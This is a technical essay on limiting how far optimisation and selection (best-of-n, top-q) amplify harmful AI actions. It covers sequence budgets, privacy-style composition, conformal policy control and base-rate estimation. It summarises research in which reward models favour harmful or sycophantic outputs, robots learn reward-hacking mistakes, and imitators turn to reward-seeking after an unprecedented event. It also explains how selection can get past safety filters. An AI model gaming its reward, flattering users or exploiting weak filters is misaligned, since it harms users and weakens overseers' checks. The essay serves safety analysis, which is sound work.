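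A search can build a plan step by step by drawing m continuations from the base distribution at each of L steps and keeping the best. This makes any given plan at most m^L times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In the example, keeping the better of two coin flips for each of the 20 choices takes only 40 flips but allows up to 20 bits of selection. It produces the harmful plan 0.32% of the time, more than 3,000 times the base rate.

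Wachi and colleagues suggest that adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more than independent draws do. An operator can run such a search many times with fixed settings, treat the final results as the base distribution, and measure p there. The operator then needs to account only for the steps after the search. If the search often finds harmful plans, p will be high and may leave no budget for those steps.

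## Budgets over many decisions

Dividing a yearly tolerance among decisions works when a single decision is enough to cause each harm, as when each bad drug dose injures one patient. Other harms take several decisions. The trading fund could buy enough of a metal to control its price through hundreds of small purchases that would each be harmless alone. The harm event is then a set of sequences of actions.

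Suppose a system makes T decisions, and its probability ratio never exceeds 2^b at any of them, whatever happened before. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, each given what came before, so the ratios multiply:

P(sequence)/P₀(sequence) ≤ 2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b = 2^(b·T)

Adding up the harmful sequences gives

P(joint harm) ≤ 2^(b·T) · p_seq

where p_seq is the probability that T ordinary decisions in a row would produce the harm. Outside events such as price changes cancel out of the ratio, as long as they respond in the same way to the same actions however the system chose them.

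### Two games and a million trades

Taylor illustrates the multiplication with two games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The base distribution makes every number equally likely. A system that selects from the top 12.5% in each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. Random play would do so 1 time in 64, so if all the harm comes from such pairs, selection multiplies the expected harm by 64.

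The system could instead rank pairs by their total score and draw from the top 12.5%, which are the pairs that score at least 1.5. The harmful pairs make up an eighth of these, so the system picks one of them one time in eight, and the expected harm is only 8 times that of random play. If each game had its own harm, selecting in each game separately would also multiply the total expected harm by at most 8.

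MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly. In Taylor's second example, a system buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of 50%. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program. If the record happens to be the code of a hostile AI, this launches the AI.

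One bit of selection per trade is enough to make any particular sequence of a million trades certain, even though random trading produces that sequence with a probability of 2^-1,000,000. Because no single trade is more than twice as likely as under random trading, an operator who assumed that costs add would wrongly conclude that the system is at most twice as costly.

Taylor thinks independent selection is usually not dangerous and does not expect it to cause this disaster. Ranking each trade by its own profit does not favor trades that spell out a program. Taylor leaves open which assumption about costs would allow independent selection but rule out the program-writing trader.

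This optimism seems justified when each score covers only the immediate result of one decision, but less so when scores include long-run effects. If the fund scores each purchase by its effect on final profit, purchases that bring it closer to cornering the market will score higher, so selection will favour the same harmful plan at every step.

### A budget for the whole sequence

An operator who cannot rule out joint harm needs a total budget, B, for the whole sequence. If τ_seq is the highest tolerated probability of joint harm, then

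B ≤ log₂(τ_seq/p_seq), or B/T bits per decision if the operator divides it equally

A budget of 10 bits allows the probability of a joint harm to rise by a factor of at most 1,024, so a harm with a base probability of 1 in a million would happen at most about 0.1% of the time. Over 20 steps, the budget leaves half a bit per step, so the system has to draw from the top 71% of actions each time. Drawing from the top half instead uses 1 bit per step, or 20 bits in total. That allows a factor of 2^20, or about a million, which raises the bound on the same harm to 1.

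Selection can reach both of these limits in the earlier example of 20 coin-flip choices, where yes always scores higher and harm occurs only if all 20 answers are yes. A system that draws from the top half answers yes every time, so it always does harm. A system that draws from the top 71% answers yes about 71% of the time, and the probability that it answers yes all 20 times is about 1 in 1,000.

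The table shows what a total of 10 bits allows for sequences of different lengths.

| Decisions in the sequence | Bits per decision | Fraction to draw from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | top 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.5 | top 71% |
| 100 | 0.1 | top 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | top 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | top 99.993% |

When a single decision can cause the harm, doubling the number of decisions reduces the selection budget for each by one bit. When the harm comes from many decisions together, doubling the number halves the budget for each. In that case, a system that makes 100,000 decisions on a total budget of 10 bits can discard only about the worst 1 in 14,000 actions at each decision.

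The operator can divide the budget unequally and set each decision's share as it arises. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes the corresponding rule for privacy, in which each step's share can depend on earlier results as long as the total stays within the limit for every possible sequence of results. A system with 10 bits for 20 decisions could make 16 by random draw and spend 2.5 bits on each of the four most important, which means choosing from the top 18% of options.

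p_seq may be much higher than expected if the base distribution is a learned imitation of people. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised imitator that gives some probability to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to patterns with short descriptions. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator still gives some probability to people responding by single-mindedly pursuing reward, because nothing in its data contradicts this. A system could therefore behave normally until some simple unprecedented event, then seek reward almost optimally from then on.

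The number of bits this takes depends on the lengths of the descriptions of the event and the goal, and on a term for the imitator's own predictions, but not on how many steps follow. Cohen and colleagues state the result for a limit on lifetime KL divergence, but their proof also covers a cap on the ratio. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. An operator who measures p_seq in real people's behaviour could therefore badly underestimate it for a model that imitates them.

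### Why privacy budgets stretch further

Differential privacy also limits probability ratios over many steps, and its budgets can last much longer. The method adds random noise to published statistics so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction, where ε is the privacy loss. Steinke (2022) proves in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that these ratios multiply over independent releases, so the total privacy loss from k releases is at most k · ε.

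Steinke shows that this total is exact for the worst possible results but that such results are very rare. With one common type of noise, the worst case requires all k noise values to be positive, which has a probability of 2^-k. In most sequences, some results suggest that the person's data are included and others suggest the opposite, so their effects partly cancel. If the publisher accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the total loss can grow with roughly the square root of k. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) gives the formula

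total loss ≤ √(2k · ln(1/δ)) · ε + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

For 1,000 releases with ε = 0.01, the simple sum is 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000. With δ set to one in a million, the formula gives 1.76, or a factor of about 6. The second term limits the average loss, and *Concentrated Differential Privacy* shows that the actual loss rarely far exceeds this average. Because that term grows in proportion to k, the total eventually grows faster than the square root of k. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states the square-root rate for k below 1/ε², which is 10,000 releases here.

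Exact top-q selection gets no such reduction. Suppose a system discards the lowest-scoring 1% of actions at each of 1,000 steps, which gives nearly the same cap on the ratio as ε = 0.01. Every action it can take, apart from one at the boundary, has the maximum ratio of 1/0.99, so the logarithm of the ratio is b at every step and b · T for the sequence. Random draws from the base distribution would avoid the worst 1% at all 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. The system always avoids it, so its sequences are about 23,000 times as likely as under the base distribution.

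A rule that favours better actions without excluding any can get the saving. Suppose the system picks from the better-scoring half of actions 50.5% of the time and from the worse half 49.5% of the time. No action is more than 1.01 times as likely as before, and the privacy formula limits the probability of any joint harm over 1,000 steps to about 6 times its base probability, plus a δ of one in a million. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rule gains 0.0025 per step on average, half as much as discarding the worst 1%. Giving up half the gain to cut the factor from 23,000 to 6 seems worthwhile, provided that δ is well below the tolerated probability of harm.

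Ratios also multiply when a user repeatedly prompts a near access-free model. In the earlier construction with a coin-flipping safe model and a k of 0.1, the bound on the probability of reproducing a 1,000-bit text reaches 1 after 10,000 prompts. Cohen proposes a different guarantee that covers whatever the user finally produces, however many prompts that takes. Differentially private training can provide this guarantee if no copyrighted material appears in more than one training item. The privacy limit applies to the trained model, so further prompts don't use up any more of it.

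### Selecting whole plans

The system can avoid multiplying ratios by treating a whole plan as one action. It draws complete plans from the base distribution, ranks them by total score and selects once, as in the second version of Taylor's game. The budget of B bits then applies to that single choice, however many steps the plan has.

Selecting whole plans also raises the average score more than selecting at each step with the same total number of bits. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. Random plans score 10 on average. Using half a bit at each step raises the average to 12.9, while using all 10 bits on whole plans raises it to about 14.3. With 1,000 steps, the same 10 bits raise the average by only 3.5 if the system divides them among the steps, but by about 31 if it selects whole plans. Selecting whole plans can keep a plan with a few poor steps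 if the other steps make up for them.

Selecting among complete plans takes a lot of computation, because using 10 bits requires about 1,000 plans, each of which the system has to score. A fixed list of actions also cannot respond to surprises. Carey deals with this by treating policies as the actions and scoring whole episodes, but this requires many recorded episodes. Carey had 380 recorded games of video pinball, which allow at most 8.6 bits of selection. Imitating the top 1% of episodes clearly beat ordinary imitation in a simulated hopping task, but selection did somewhat worse than ordinary imitation in pinball and in a driving task.

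Whole-plan selection also gives weaker protection against harms that need only one bad step. Half a bit of selection at each of 20 steps makes a harmful action at most 1.41 times as likely per step. Ten bits applied to whole plans can make a plan with one harmful step 1,024 times as likely. An operator worried about both kinds of harm has to check the budget for each.

### Limiting the situations a system reaches

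Even when one decision is enough to cause harm, a per-decision budget requires a base harm rate that holds in the situations the system reaches, because earlier choices can lead to situations where ordinary actions are much more dangerous.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example in *Correlated Proxies* from a simulator of diabetes treatment. A policy trained on a score that put too much weight on the cost of insulin tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose was close to normal, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw et al. prove that nearly every penalty on differences between individual actions fails to guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

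Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In the diabetes task, the base policy had a true reward of about −72,600 (higher is better). The best policy with a chi-squared penalty on individual actions did no better, at −74,800. With the penalty on visit frequencies, the reward rose to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. But visit frequencies are hard to calculate, so they train a second neural network to estimate them. This makes the method useful for training, but an estimate cannot provide the strict cap that a selection budget needs.

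Kosoy worked out a version with a strict cap for problems with a finite number of situations and known probabilities of moving between them. Each visit to a situation may do some hidden harm, which is never negative, and later visits count for less. If the system visits each situation at most 2^b times as often as the base policy does, its total expected harm is at most 2^b times the base policy's, whatever the number of steps. The proof is the same as for a single decision, with visits in place of actions.

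Kosoy shows that the best policy of this kind can choose each action from the current situation alone. A computer can find such a policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy first proved this for close approximations and then, in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), for exact solutions.

The method can cover joint harm if the description of a situation includes everything that matters, such as how much of the metal the fund already holds. But the description may become impossibly large. For Taylor's stock trader, it would have to include the full record of trades, which could take 2^1,000,000 different forms.

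### Resets, limited memory and assumptions about harm

If harm cannot build up across tasks, each task can have its own budget, and the risks of separate tasks add. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year in 5,000 tasks of 20 decisions each. Tolerating a 1% chance of harm per year means tolerating a chance of 2 × 10^-6 per task. If ordinary behaviour does harm in 2 × 10^-9 of tasks, each task has a budget of 9.97 bits, or just under half a bit per decision. A single budget of about 10 bits for the whole year would allow 0.0001 bits per decision.

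To separate tasks in this way, the operator has to reset the system between them, which erases anything useful it learned. Clearing the system's memory may not be enough, because its earlier actions leave traces in the world. For example, the fund still has its metal, and the record of Taylor's trades is on someone else's computer.

The operator could instead let a small amount of information carry over between tasks. If all of it fits into 3 bits, each task has only eight possible starting points. The operator can measure the base harm rate from each one and use the highest rate to set the budget. The budget then covers the worst that selection in earlier tasks can do, which is to produce the most dangerous starting point. If the system kept several pages of notes, there would be too many starting points to test.

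The budget can also be larger if each harm depends on only a few decisions. Suppose no harm depends on more than two, and the base distribution is the same at every step regardless of earlier actions. Selection of b bits per decision then makes any given pair of actions at most 2^(2b) times as likely, so the expected number of harmful pairs grows by at most the same factor. A total budget of 10 bits therefore allows 5 bits per decision, however long the sequence. The operator has to calculate that total from the expected number of harmful pairs in the whole sequence under the base distribution. This number can grow with the square of the sequence's length.

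This assumption falls between Taylor's two cases, because it allows some joint harm but not a program encoded across a million trades. It is reasonable for cases like two drugs that are dangerous only together. It would be a mistake for the trading fund, because cornering a market can take hundreds of purchases. If the harm takes 100 decisions, the same 10 bits allow only 0.1 bits per decision.

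## How much harm rises in practice, and setting the limit from data

The budgets so far assume the worst possible ranking. With real scores, amplification can be far below 2^b, or even below 1. Data on where harmful actions rank can sometimes justify a larger budget.

For best-of-n, position in the ranking determines the amplification exactly. Let u be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than a given action. A candidate wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has a probability of u^(n−1) when ties are negligible. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the action's probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging over the harm event, in proportion to base probability, gives

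amplification = average of n · u^(n−1) over harmful actions

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent formula for any behaviour of a language model. The table shows how much more or less likely an action becomes, depending on where its score falls.

| Position of the action | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | × 0.02 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
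| 90th percentile | × 3.9 | × 0.003 | almost 0 |
| 99th percentile | × 9.1 | × 37 | × 0.04 |
| 99.9th percentile | × 9.9 | × 91 | × 368 |

With 100 candidates, only actions in about the top 4.5% of scores become more likely. An action at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as likely with 100 candidates but is almost never chosen with 1,000, because at least one candidate nearly always scores higher. More selection can therefore reduce a harm if harmless actions have the highest scores, and a test with one number of candidates may not predict the harm well for another.

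### Amplification in a language model

Wachi and colleagues measured amplification on 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They drew 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses, and a reward model ranked those that passed. A different classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, classified the highest-ranked response as harmful or not.

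With a reward model called Beaver, the share of harmful winners rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256, while with another, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The responses, filter decisions and harm labels were the same in both cases, so the difference came only from how the reward models ranked the responses.

Best-of-256 counts as 8 bits of selection, which could make harm up to 256 times as likely. With Beaver, harm became 1.47 times as likely, an increase of 0.56 bits. With Skywork, harm became about a quarter less likely.

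The 8-bit figure exaggerates how far the system stayed below its limit, because a rate of 9.1% can rise only elevenfold before it reaches 100%. Harmful responses were also concentrated in some of the prompts, and no ranking can select a harmful response for a prompt that has none. A second test by Wachi and colleagues, which replaced Llama Guard with a filter called ShieldGemma, gives enough detail to estimate the real limit. The rate at which the selected response was harmful rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. On 13.8% of prompts, a harmful response was selected over at least one safe one. When both kinds had passed the filter, a harmful one was selected 35% of the time, so about 39% of prompts must have had both kinds. Another 1% had only harmful ones. An adversary choosing among the 256 responses could therefore have selected a harmful one on about 40% of prompts, or 3.3 times the starting rate.

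Beaver's actual amplification with this filter was 1.2, well below even that lower limit. But the experiment provides little evidence about rare harms, whose probability could rise by the full factor of 256. A harm that occurs once in a million responses would probably not have appeared among the 182,784 test responses. The labels also came from a classifier, which makes mistakes.

### Why harm rose with one score and fell with another

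In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the share of harmful winners rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Of all candidates, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. Safe candidates had a true value of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2. Each score was the true value plus a random error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for harmful ones.

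Harmful candidates win here because their scores vary more, although they are worse on average. Among 8,192 candidates, about 3,200 are safe and pass, but a safe candidate needs an error of five standard deviations to score above 1.8, so the expected number that do is about 0.001. Only 82 are harmful and pass, but on average about 4.5 of these score above 1.8.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, under a general condition on the upper tails of the safe and harmful candidates' scores, best-of-n selects a harmful candidate with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. The condition is that each n has a cutoff above which the average number of safe candidates shrinks toward zero as n grows, while the average number of harmful ones grows without limit. If the score's errors follow bell curves, a larger spread among harmful candidates is enough, however rare those candidates are.

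When both groups had the same small error, harmful winners disappeared by n = 32. In the language model experiment, harmful responses had the heavier upper tail under Beaver and safe responses had it under Skywork, which fits their opposite results. This doesn't prove that Skywork would stay safe at larger n, because a few harmful responses with extreme scores might not appear among 256 candidates but could dominate among 100,000.

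Limiting selection can also make a system less safe when the score favours safe actions. Wachi and colleagues tested a rule that limits the average probability ratio. With Skywork, the outputs it selected were harmful 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-256, because the limit reduced helpful selection along with harmful selection. An operator can act on this only with evidence that the score favours safe actions, and that evidence applies only to the harms that were measured.

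### Predicting which harms will grow

An operator can check for a dangerous ranking before applying any selection, by labelling a sample of ordinary actions and comparing their scores. Shapira and colleagues did this for *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

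In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made similar predictions for robots, mostly before training them. In one task, a simulated robot had to stack a red cube on a block but sometimes stacked the wrong cube. A reward model scored its attempts from camera images. The researchers compared the average scores of wrong-cube and correct stacks in three arrangements of the cubes and predicted that training would make the mistake more common in one of them. The mistake rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. Their predictions held in all nine studies, although they made the predictions for two of the studies after training.

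The check needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts for one training run. It also finds problems that a rising success rate can hide. When the robot's task was to open a particular drawer, training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9.

Average scores predict the direction of a change better than its size. Under strong selection, they can even predict the wrong direction, because a few harmful actions with extreme scores may barely affect the average. When setting a selection budget, an operator should therefore look at the top of the ranking, where samples contain the fewest actions.

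Overall harm can also fall while the remaining harm becomes harder to detect. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that in models trained against an automated safety judge, harm fell overall, but the judge missed a larger share of what remained.

### Leaving out the highest scores

If harm is concentrated at the very top of the ranking, the system can skip those options. Suppose the trading fund ignores its ten most profitable plans and draws from the next 90. If the two crash-causing plans are the most profitable of the 1,000, skipping the top ten lowers the chance of a crash from 2% to zero. If they rank between 11th and 100th, it raises the chance from 2% to 2.2%.

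The worst-case guarantee weakens only slightly. Drawing from a band containing 9% of the base distribution makes any plan at most 11.1 times as likely, which uses 3.47 bits instead of 3.32. The main drawback is the lost profit from the ten plans. Skipping the top seems worthwhile when the operator has reason to distrust extreme scores, such as a history of errors in the profit forecast.

The random draw is still necessary. A system that always took the plan at the 99th percentile would avoid the highest scores, but it would give one plan a probability of 1. On a list of 1,000 equally likely plans, that is 9.97 bits of selection, as much as always taking the top plan. A designer who knew exactly how the score's errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always choose it. But the best percentile can depend heavily on how common extreme errors are, which is the hardest part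 of the distribution to learn from data.

### Estimating the effect from past outcomes

An operator with records of ordinary behaviour can estimate how often a selecting system would do harm without running it. The operator weights each recorded action by its probability ratio, and the weighted share of harmful actions estimates the new harm rate. For best-of-n, the weight is n · u^(n−1), where u is the action's rank scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), so the operator needs only each action's rank.

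Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, use this to choose n for language models that don't reveal the probabilities of their outputs. They need one recorded outcome per prompt, plus extra unlabelled responses to work out its rank. For each n, they calculate a cautious lower limit on the improvement over ordinary sampling. They choose the n with the highest limit, or n = 1 if no limit is above zero.

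These estimates become noisier as n grows, because a few high-scoring records receive most of the weight. With simple weighting, 1,000 records give about as much information about best-of-100 as 20 direct observations, which is too few to show that a harm rate is below 1%. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a model that predicts outcomes, but their method is designed to improve average results and does not keep a particular harm below a tolerance.

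### Conformal policy control, step by step

Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control to keep harm within a stated tolerance. *Conformal* methods use held-back data to set a threshold, and their guarantee doesn't require a correct model of how the data arose. Here the threshold is β, the ceiling at which an optimised policy's probability ratios are clipped. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the method works as follows.

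1. The operator runs a policy that already meets the tolerance, labels each of its actions as harmful or harmless, and holds back some of these records.
2. Developers train an optimised policy by any method they like.
3. For a candidate ceiling β, the method divides the clipped policy's probability of each held-back action by the safe policy's probability. The result is the action's weight.
4. It calculates the weighted share of harmful actions. It also adds one imaginary harmful action with the largest weight it considers possible, to stand for the next action, whose outcome nobody has seen.
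5. It starts with a very low ceiling, where the clipped policy nearly copies the safe one, and raises the ceiling step by step. It stops when the adjusted estimate passes the tolerance, and the system uses the last ceiling that met it.

The direction of the search matters because the estimated harm rate can fall again as the ceiling rises. A search that starts at the highest ceiling and works down could stop at one that looks safe only by luck. A search that starts at the lowest accepts a ceiling only if every lower one it tested also passed.

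A simplified example shows how the data change the budget. Suppose the trading fund has 10,000 labelled plans from its base distribution, of which 20 are harmful, and tolerates a 1% chance of harm. It uses top-q selection instead of clipping, so each plan in the top fraction has a weight of 1/q and every other plan has a weight of zero. With k harmful plans in the top fraction, the adjusted estimate is

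(k + 1)/q ÷ (10,000 + 1/q)

| Where the 20 harmful plans rank | Smallest fraction allowed | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| All in the lower half | top 1% | 6.6 |
| 5 at the very top, 15 in the lower half | top 6% | 4.0 |
| All at the very top | top 21% | 2.2 |

With a base harm rate of 0.2%, the worst-case formula allows 2.32 bits in every row. The limit set from data is over four bits higher if the harmful plans all rank low. If they all rank at the top, it is slightly lower than the formula's limit because the calculation includes the imaginary harmful plan.

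Even if none of the 10,000 plans were harmful, the imaginary plan would limit the fund to about 6.6 bits, so a clean record never counts as proof that harm is impossible. The worst-case formula gives nearly the same limit with a base harm rate of 1 in 10,000.

### What the experiments and the guarantee cover

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in a simulation of protein design. Without control, over 80% of the model's proposals became infeasible as training continued, meaning they broke the simulation's rules. With the method, the researchers could hold this rate down by choosing a tolerance. Moderate control, with a tolerance above 0.6, gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

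In another experiment, a program chose which data points to learn from, some of which were infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible choices near the tolerance of 0.2 on three datasets while the program's prediction errors fell. In a third experiment, with a tolerance of 0.4, the method kept violations well below the limit, while a standard optimisation method exceeded it.

These tolerances are far looser than those regulators set for deaths. To use 6.64 bits at a tolerance of 10^-6, an operator would need about 100 million labelled actions, with no harm among those the system favours. A related method from the same paper removes doubtful claims from medical answers. It worked at tolerances from 0.5% to 10%, but it does not control how far a policy departs from a safe one.

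The guarantee averages over situations and over the data the operator might have collected. If the fund's true harm rate were 3 in 10,000, the fund would still find no harmful plans among 10,000 about 5% of the time. It would then draw from its top 1%, where the chance of harm could be as high as 3%.

The proven limit is also looser than the stated tolerance, by an amount that depends on how much the chosen ceiling would change if one record were replaced. With a tolerance of 1%, an average relative change of 5% raises the proven limit to almost 6%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, while the working version of the method approximates them. The method therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare disasters, for which a small absolute error can exceed the tolerance.

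The method works only if situations stay similar to those in the records, as with any measured harm rate. It also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which companies that sell access to language models often don't provide.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of calibration to AI agents that operate phones. A model estimates the risk of each action the agent proposes, and labelled examples set the highest risk at which the agent may act without asking. At a setting of 1%, the formula limits harmful executions to 1% of all proposals, although *CORA* describes the limit as 1% of the actions the agent carries out. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the actions it takes could be harmful.

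### Harms that nobody has observed

Records can show where a harm ranks only if someone has recognised and labelled it. For any other harm, every record counts as harmless, so the weighted estimate leaves that harm out. More data labelled the same way would not help.

The ranking of observed harms is also a poor guide to the ranking of unobserved ones. Designers tend to correct a score for the harms they have seen, so those harms may rank low because of corrections that unobserved harms have not had. If the trading fund's developers penalise plans like those that caused past crashes, its records may show that such plans rank low, but a plan that disrupts the market in a new way could still rank first.

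For unobserved harms, the operator must still use the worst-case formula, log₂(τ/p), with an upper limit on p established some other way. The smaller of the two budgets then applies. Suppose the fund's data allow 6.6 bits for crashes, but the operator can establish only that unrecognised harms have a base rate of at most 10^-6, and tolerates a probability of 10^-5. The fund may then use 3.32 bits. This is one bit more than the 2.32 it could use before it knew where crashes rank, when the worst-case formula set the limit for crashes too. Labelling more crashes would not raise the limit further.

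## Safety margins, and a full worked calculation

The worst-case formula, log₂(τ/p), is only as reliable as the numbers an operator enters. If the true base harm rate could be k times the figure entered, the operator needs to subtract a *margin* of log₂ k bits from the budget. Some errors don't multiply p by a known factor, such as a mistake in the reasoning that may invalidate the whole calculation. The operator covers these errors by reducing τ before calculating the budget.

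Suppose the trading fund replaces its list of 1,000 plans with a language model that writes plans. The developers assert that one plan in a million would cause a crash, and the fund tolerates a 10^-4 chance of a crash per decision. Under these figures, the fund can allow 6.64 bits of selection per decision, but nobody has yet checked the developers' figure.

### What a clean test shows

The fund draws n plans at random from the model, examines them all, and finds none that would cause a crash. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

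With a million clean plans, the limit is 3 × 10^-6 and the budget is log₂ 33.3, or 5.06 bits. The margin for a finite sample is 1.58 bits. The fund would need three million clean plans to bring the budget back to 6.64 bits.

The rule depends on assumptions about the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, discuss a system that survives 4,602 tests, which shows with 99% confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 1,000. This conclusion holds only if the checker reports every failure and each kind of test case appears as often as it would in real use. If the fund's analysts recognise only half of the plans that would cause a crash, the limit on p doubles and the budget falls by another bit. If they never recognise a particular harm, a clean test puts no limit on its probability.

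### An upper limit or a mean

An operator who can describe their uncertainty about p as a probability distribution may not need an upper limit. The chance of harm on the next decision is an average over the possible values of p, so it is at most 2^b times the mean of p. Bishop and colleagues make the same point about software, where the chance that a randomly chosen use fails equals the mean of the assessor's probability distribution for the failure rate.

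But after a clean test, the mean depends heavily on the *prior*, which is what the operator believed about p beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that several priors meant to express ignorance give different means when a test finds no events. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives a mean of about 1/n. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, gives half that, and others give means arbitrarily close to zero. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate for comparing medical procedures.

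| Figure entered for p after a million clean draws | Value | Budget at τ = 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% upper limit | 4.6 × 10^-6 | 4.44 bits |
| 95% upper limit | 3 × 10^-6 | 5.06 bits |
| Mean, uniform prior | 10^-6 | 6.64 bits |
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 5 × 10^-7 | 7.64 bits |
| Quigley and colleagues' estimate | 4 × 10^-7 | 7.97 bits |

Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should use a prior that candidly reflects what they know, rather than be deliberately pessimistic. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the reaction rate is 1.8%, although the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. A prior centred on the old agent's record gives a mean of 0.022%. Using that mean instead of the upper limit would add 6.4 bits to a selection budget.

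This is good advice where a similar product has a long record. A new AI system may have no such predecessor, which leaves its developer free to choose a favourable prior. When a clean test is the main evidence, it is reasonable to enter the 95% limit. Doing so has about the same effect as using a prior based on three harms already seen.

The mean of p can be a more cautious choice than an upper limit. Suppose an operator is 96% sure that p is 10^-8 but thinks there is a 4% chance that it is 10^-3. The 95% limit is 10^-8, which appears to allow 13.3 bits. Using all 13.3 bits could cause harm about 4% of the time, because selection can make harm certain if p is 10^-3. The mean of p is 4 × 10^-5, which allows 1.32 bits. An operator who knows of a small chance of a much higher rate should use the mean.

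A long clean test makes such high rates very unlikely. If p were 10^-5, only about one test in 22,000 would get through a million draws without a harm. The fund can also get a guarantee that needs no prior by deciding in advance to use selection only if the test is clean. For any p, the chance that the test is clean and the next decision then does harm is at most (1 − p)^n · 2^b · p. This bound peaks at about 0.37 · 2^b/n, when p is about 1/n. With a million draws and 5.06 bits, that is 1.2 × 10^-5. Failed tests count as safe outcomes in this guarantee, so it means less to someone who already knows that the test was clean.

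Bengio and colleagues face the same choice when several theories predict different amounts of harm. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member holds the true theory. The average of the members' estimates may understate the danger if that member is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't. They tested both rules in a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward that was too high caused an explosion that ended the game. Filtering actions by the average estimate prevented explosions when the permitted risk was low, but allowed many when it was higher. When the other rule counted many theories as plausible, filtering by the most pessimistic of them allowed few explosions but rejected almost every action.

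### Why averaging bits goes wrong

Suppose the operator trusts two experts equally. One puts p at 10^-8 and the other at 10^-4, and τ is 10^-3. The first estimate allows 16.61 bits and the second 3.32. Averaging the two allowances would give 9.97 bits, but this averages the logarithms of the two rates rather than the rates themselves.

A budget of 9.97 bits can multiply the probability of harm by about 1,000. That probability is then at most 10^-5 if the first expert is right, but can reach 10% if the second is right. The average of these two bounds is about 5%, fifty times the tolerance.

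Averaging bits fails because harm grows exponentially with bits. The average is 6.64 bits too low in one case, which prevents very little harm, and 6.64 bits too high in the other, which causes a hundred times the tolerated harm. The operator should average the rates instead. The mean of p is about 5 × 10^-5, which allows 4.32 bits. If the second expert is right, harm can still happen 0.2% of the time, twice the tolerance. To stay within the tolerance whichever expert is right, the operator can allow at most 3.32 bits.

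### When some situations are riskier than others

The figure from the fund's test is an average over the situations tested. Suppose a tenth of the test plans were for turbulent markets and the rest for calm ones, and the average base harm rate really is 10^-6. If all the harm occurs in turbulent markets, the rate there is 10^-5. It can't be higher, because the turbulent-market plans alone would then push the average above 10^-6.

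If the system never uses more than 6.64 bits in any situation, harm becomes at most 100 times as likely in each, so the average probability of harm stays at or below 10^-4. This holds however p varies between situations, provided that each situation occurs as often as it did in the test. But in turbulent markets the probability of harm can reach 10^-3, so anyone who depends on the fund then faces up to ten times the tolerated risk.

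Even the average guarantee fails if turbulent markets become more common. If they rose from a tenth of decisions to half, the average base harm rate would rise to 5 × 10^-6 and the average probability of harm could reach 5 × 10^-4.

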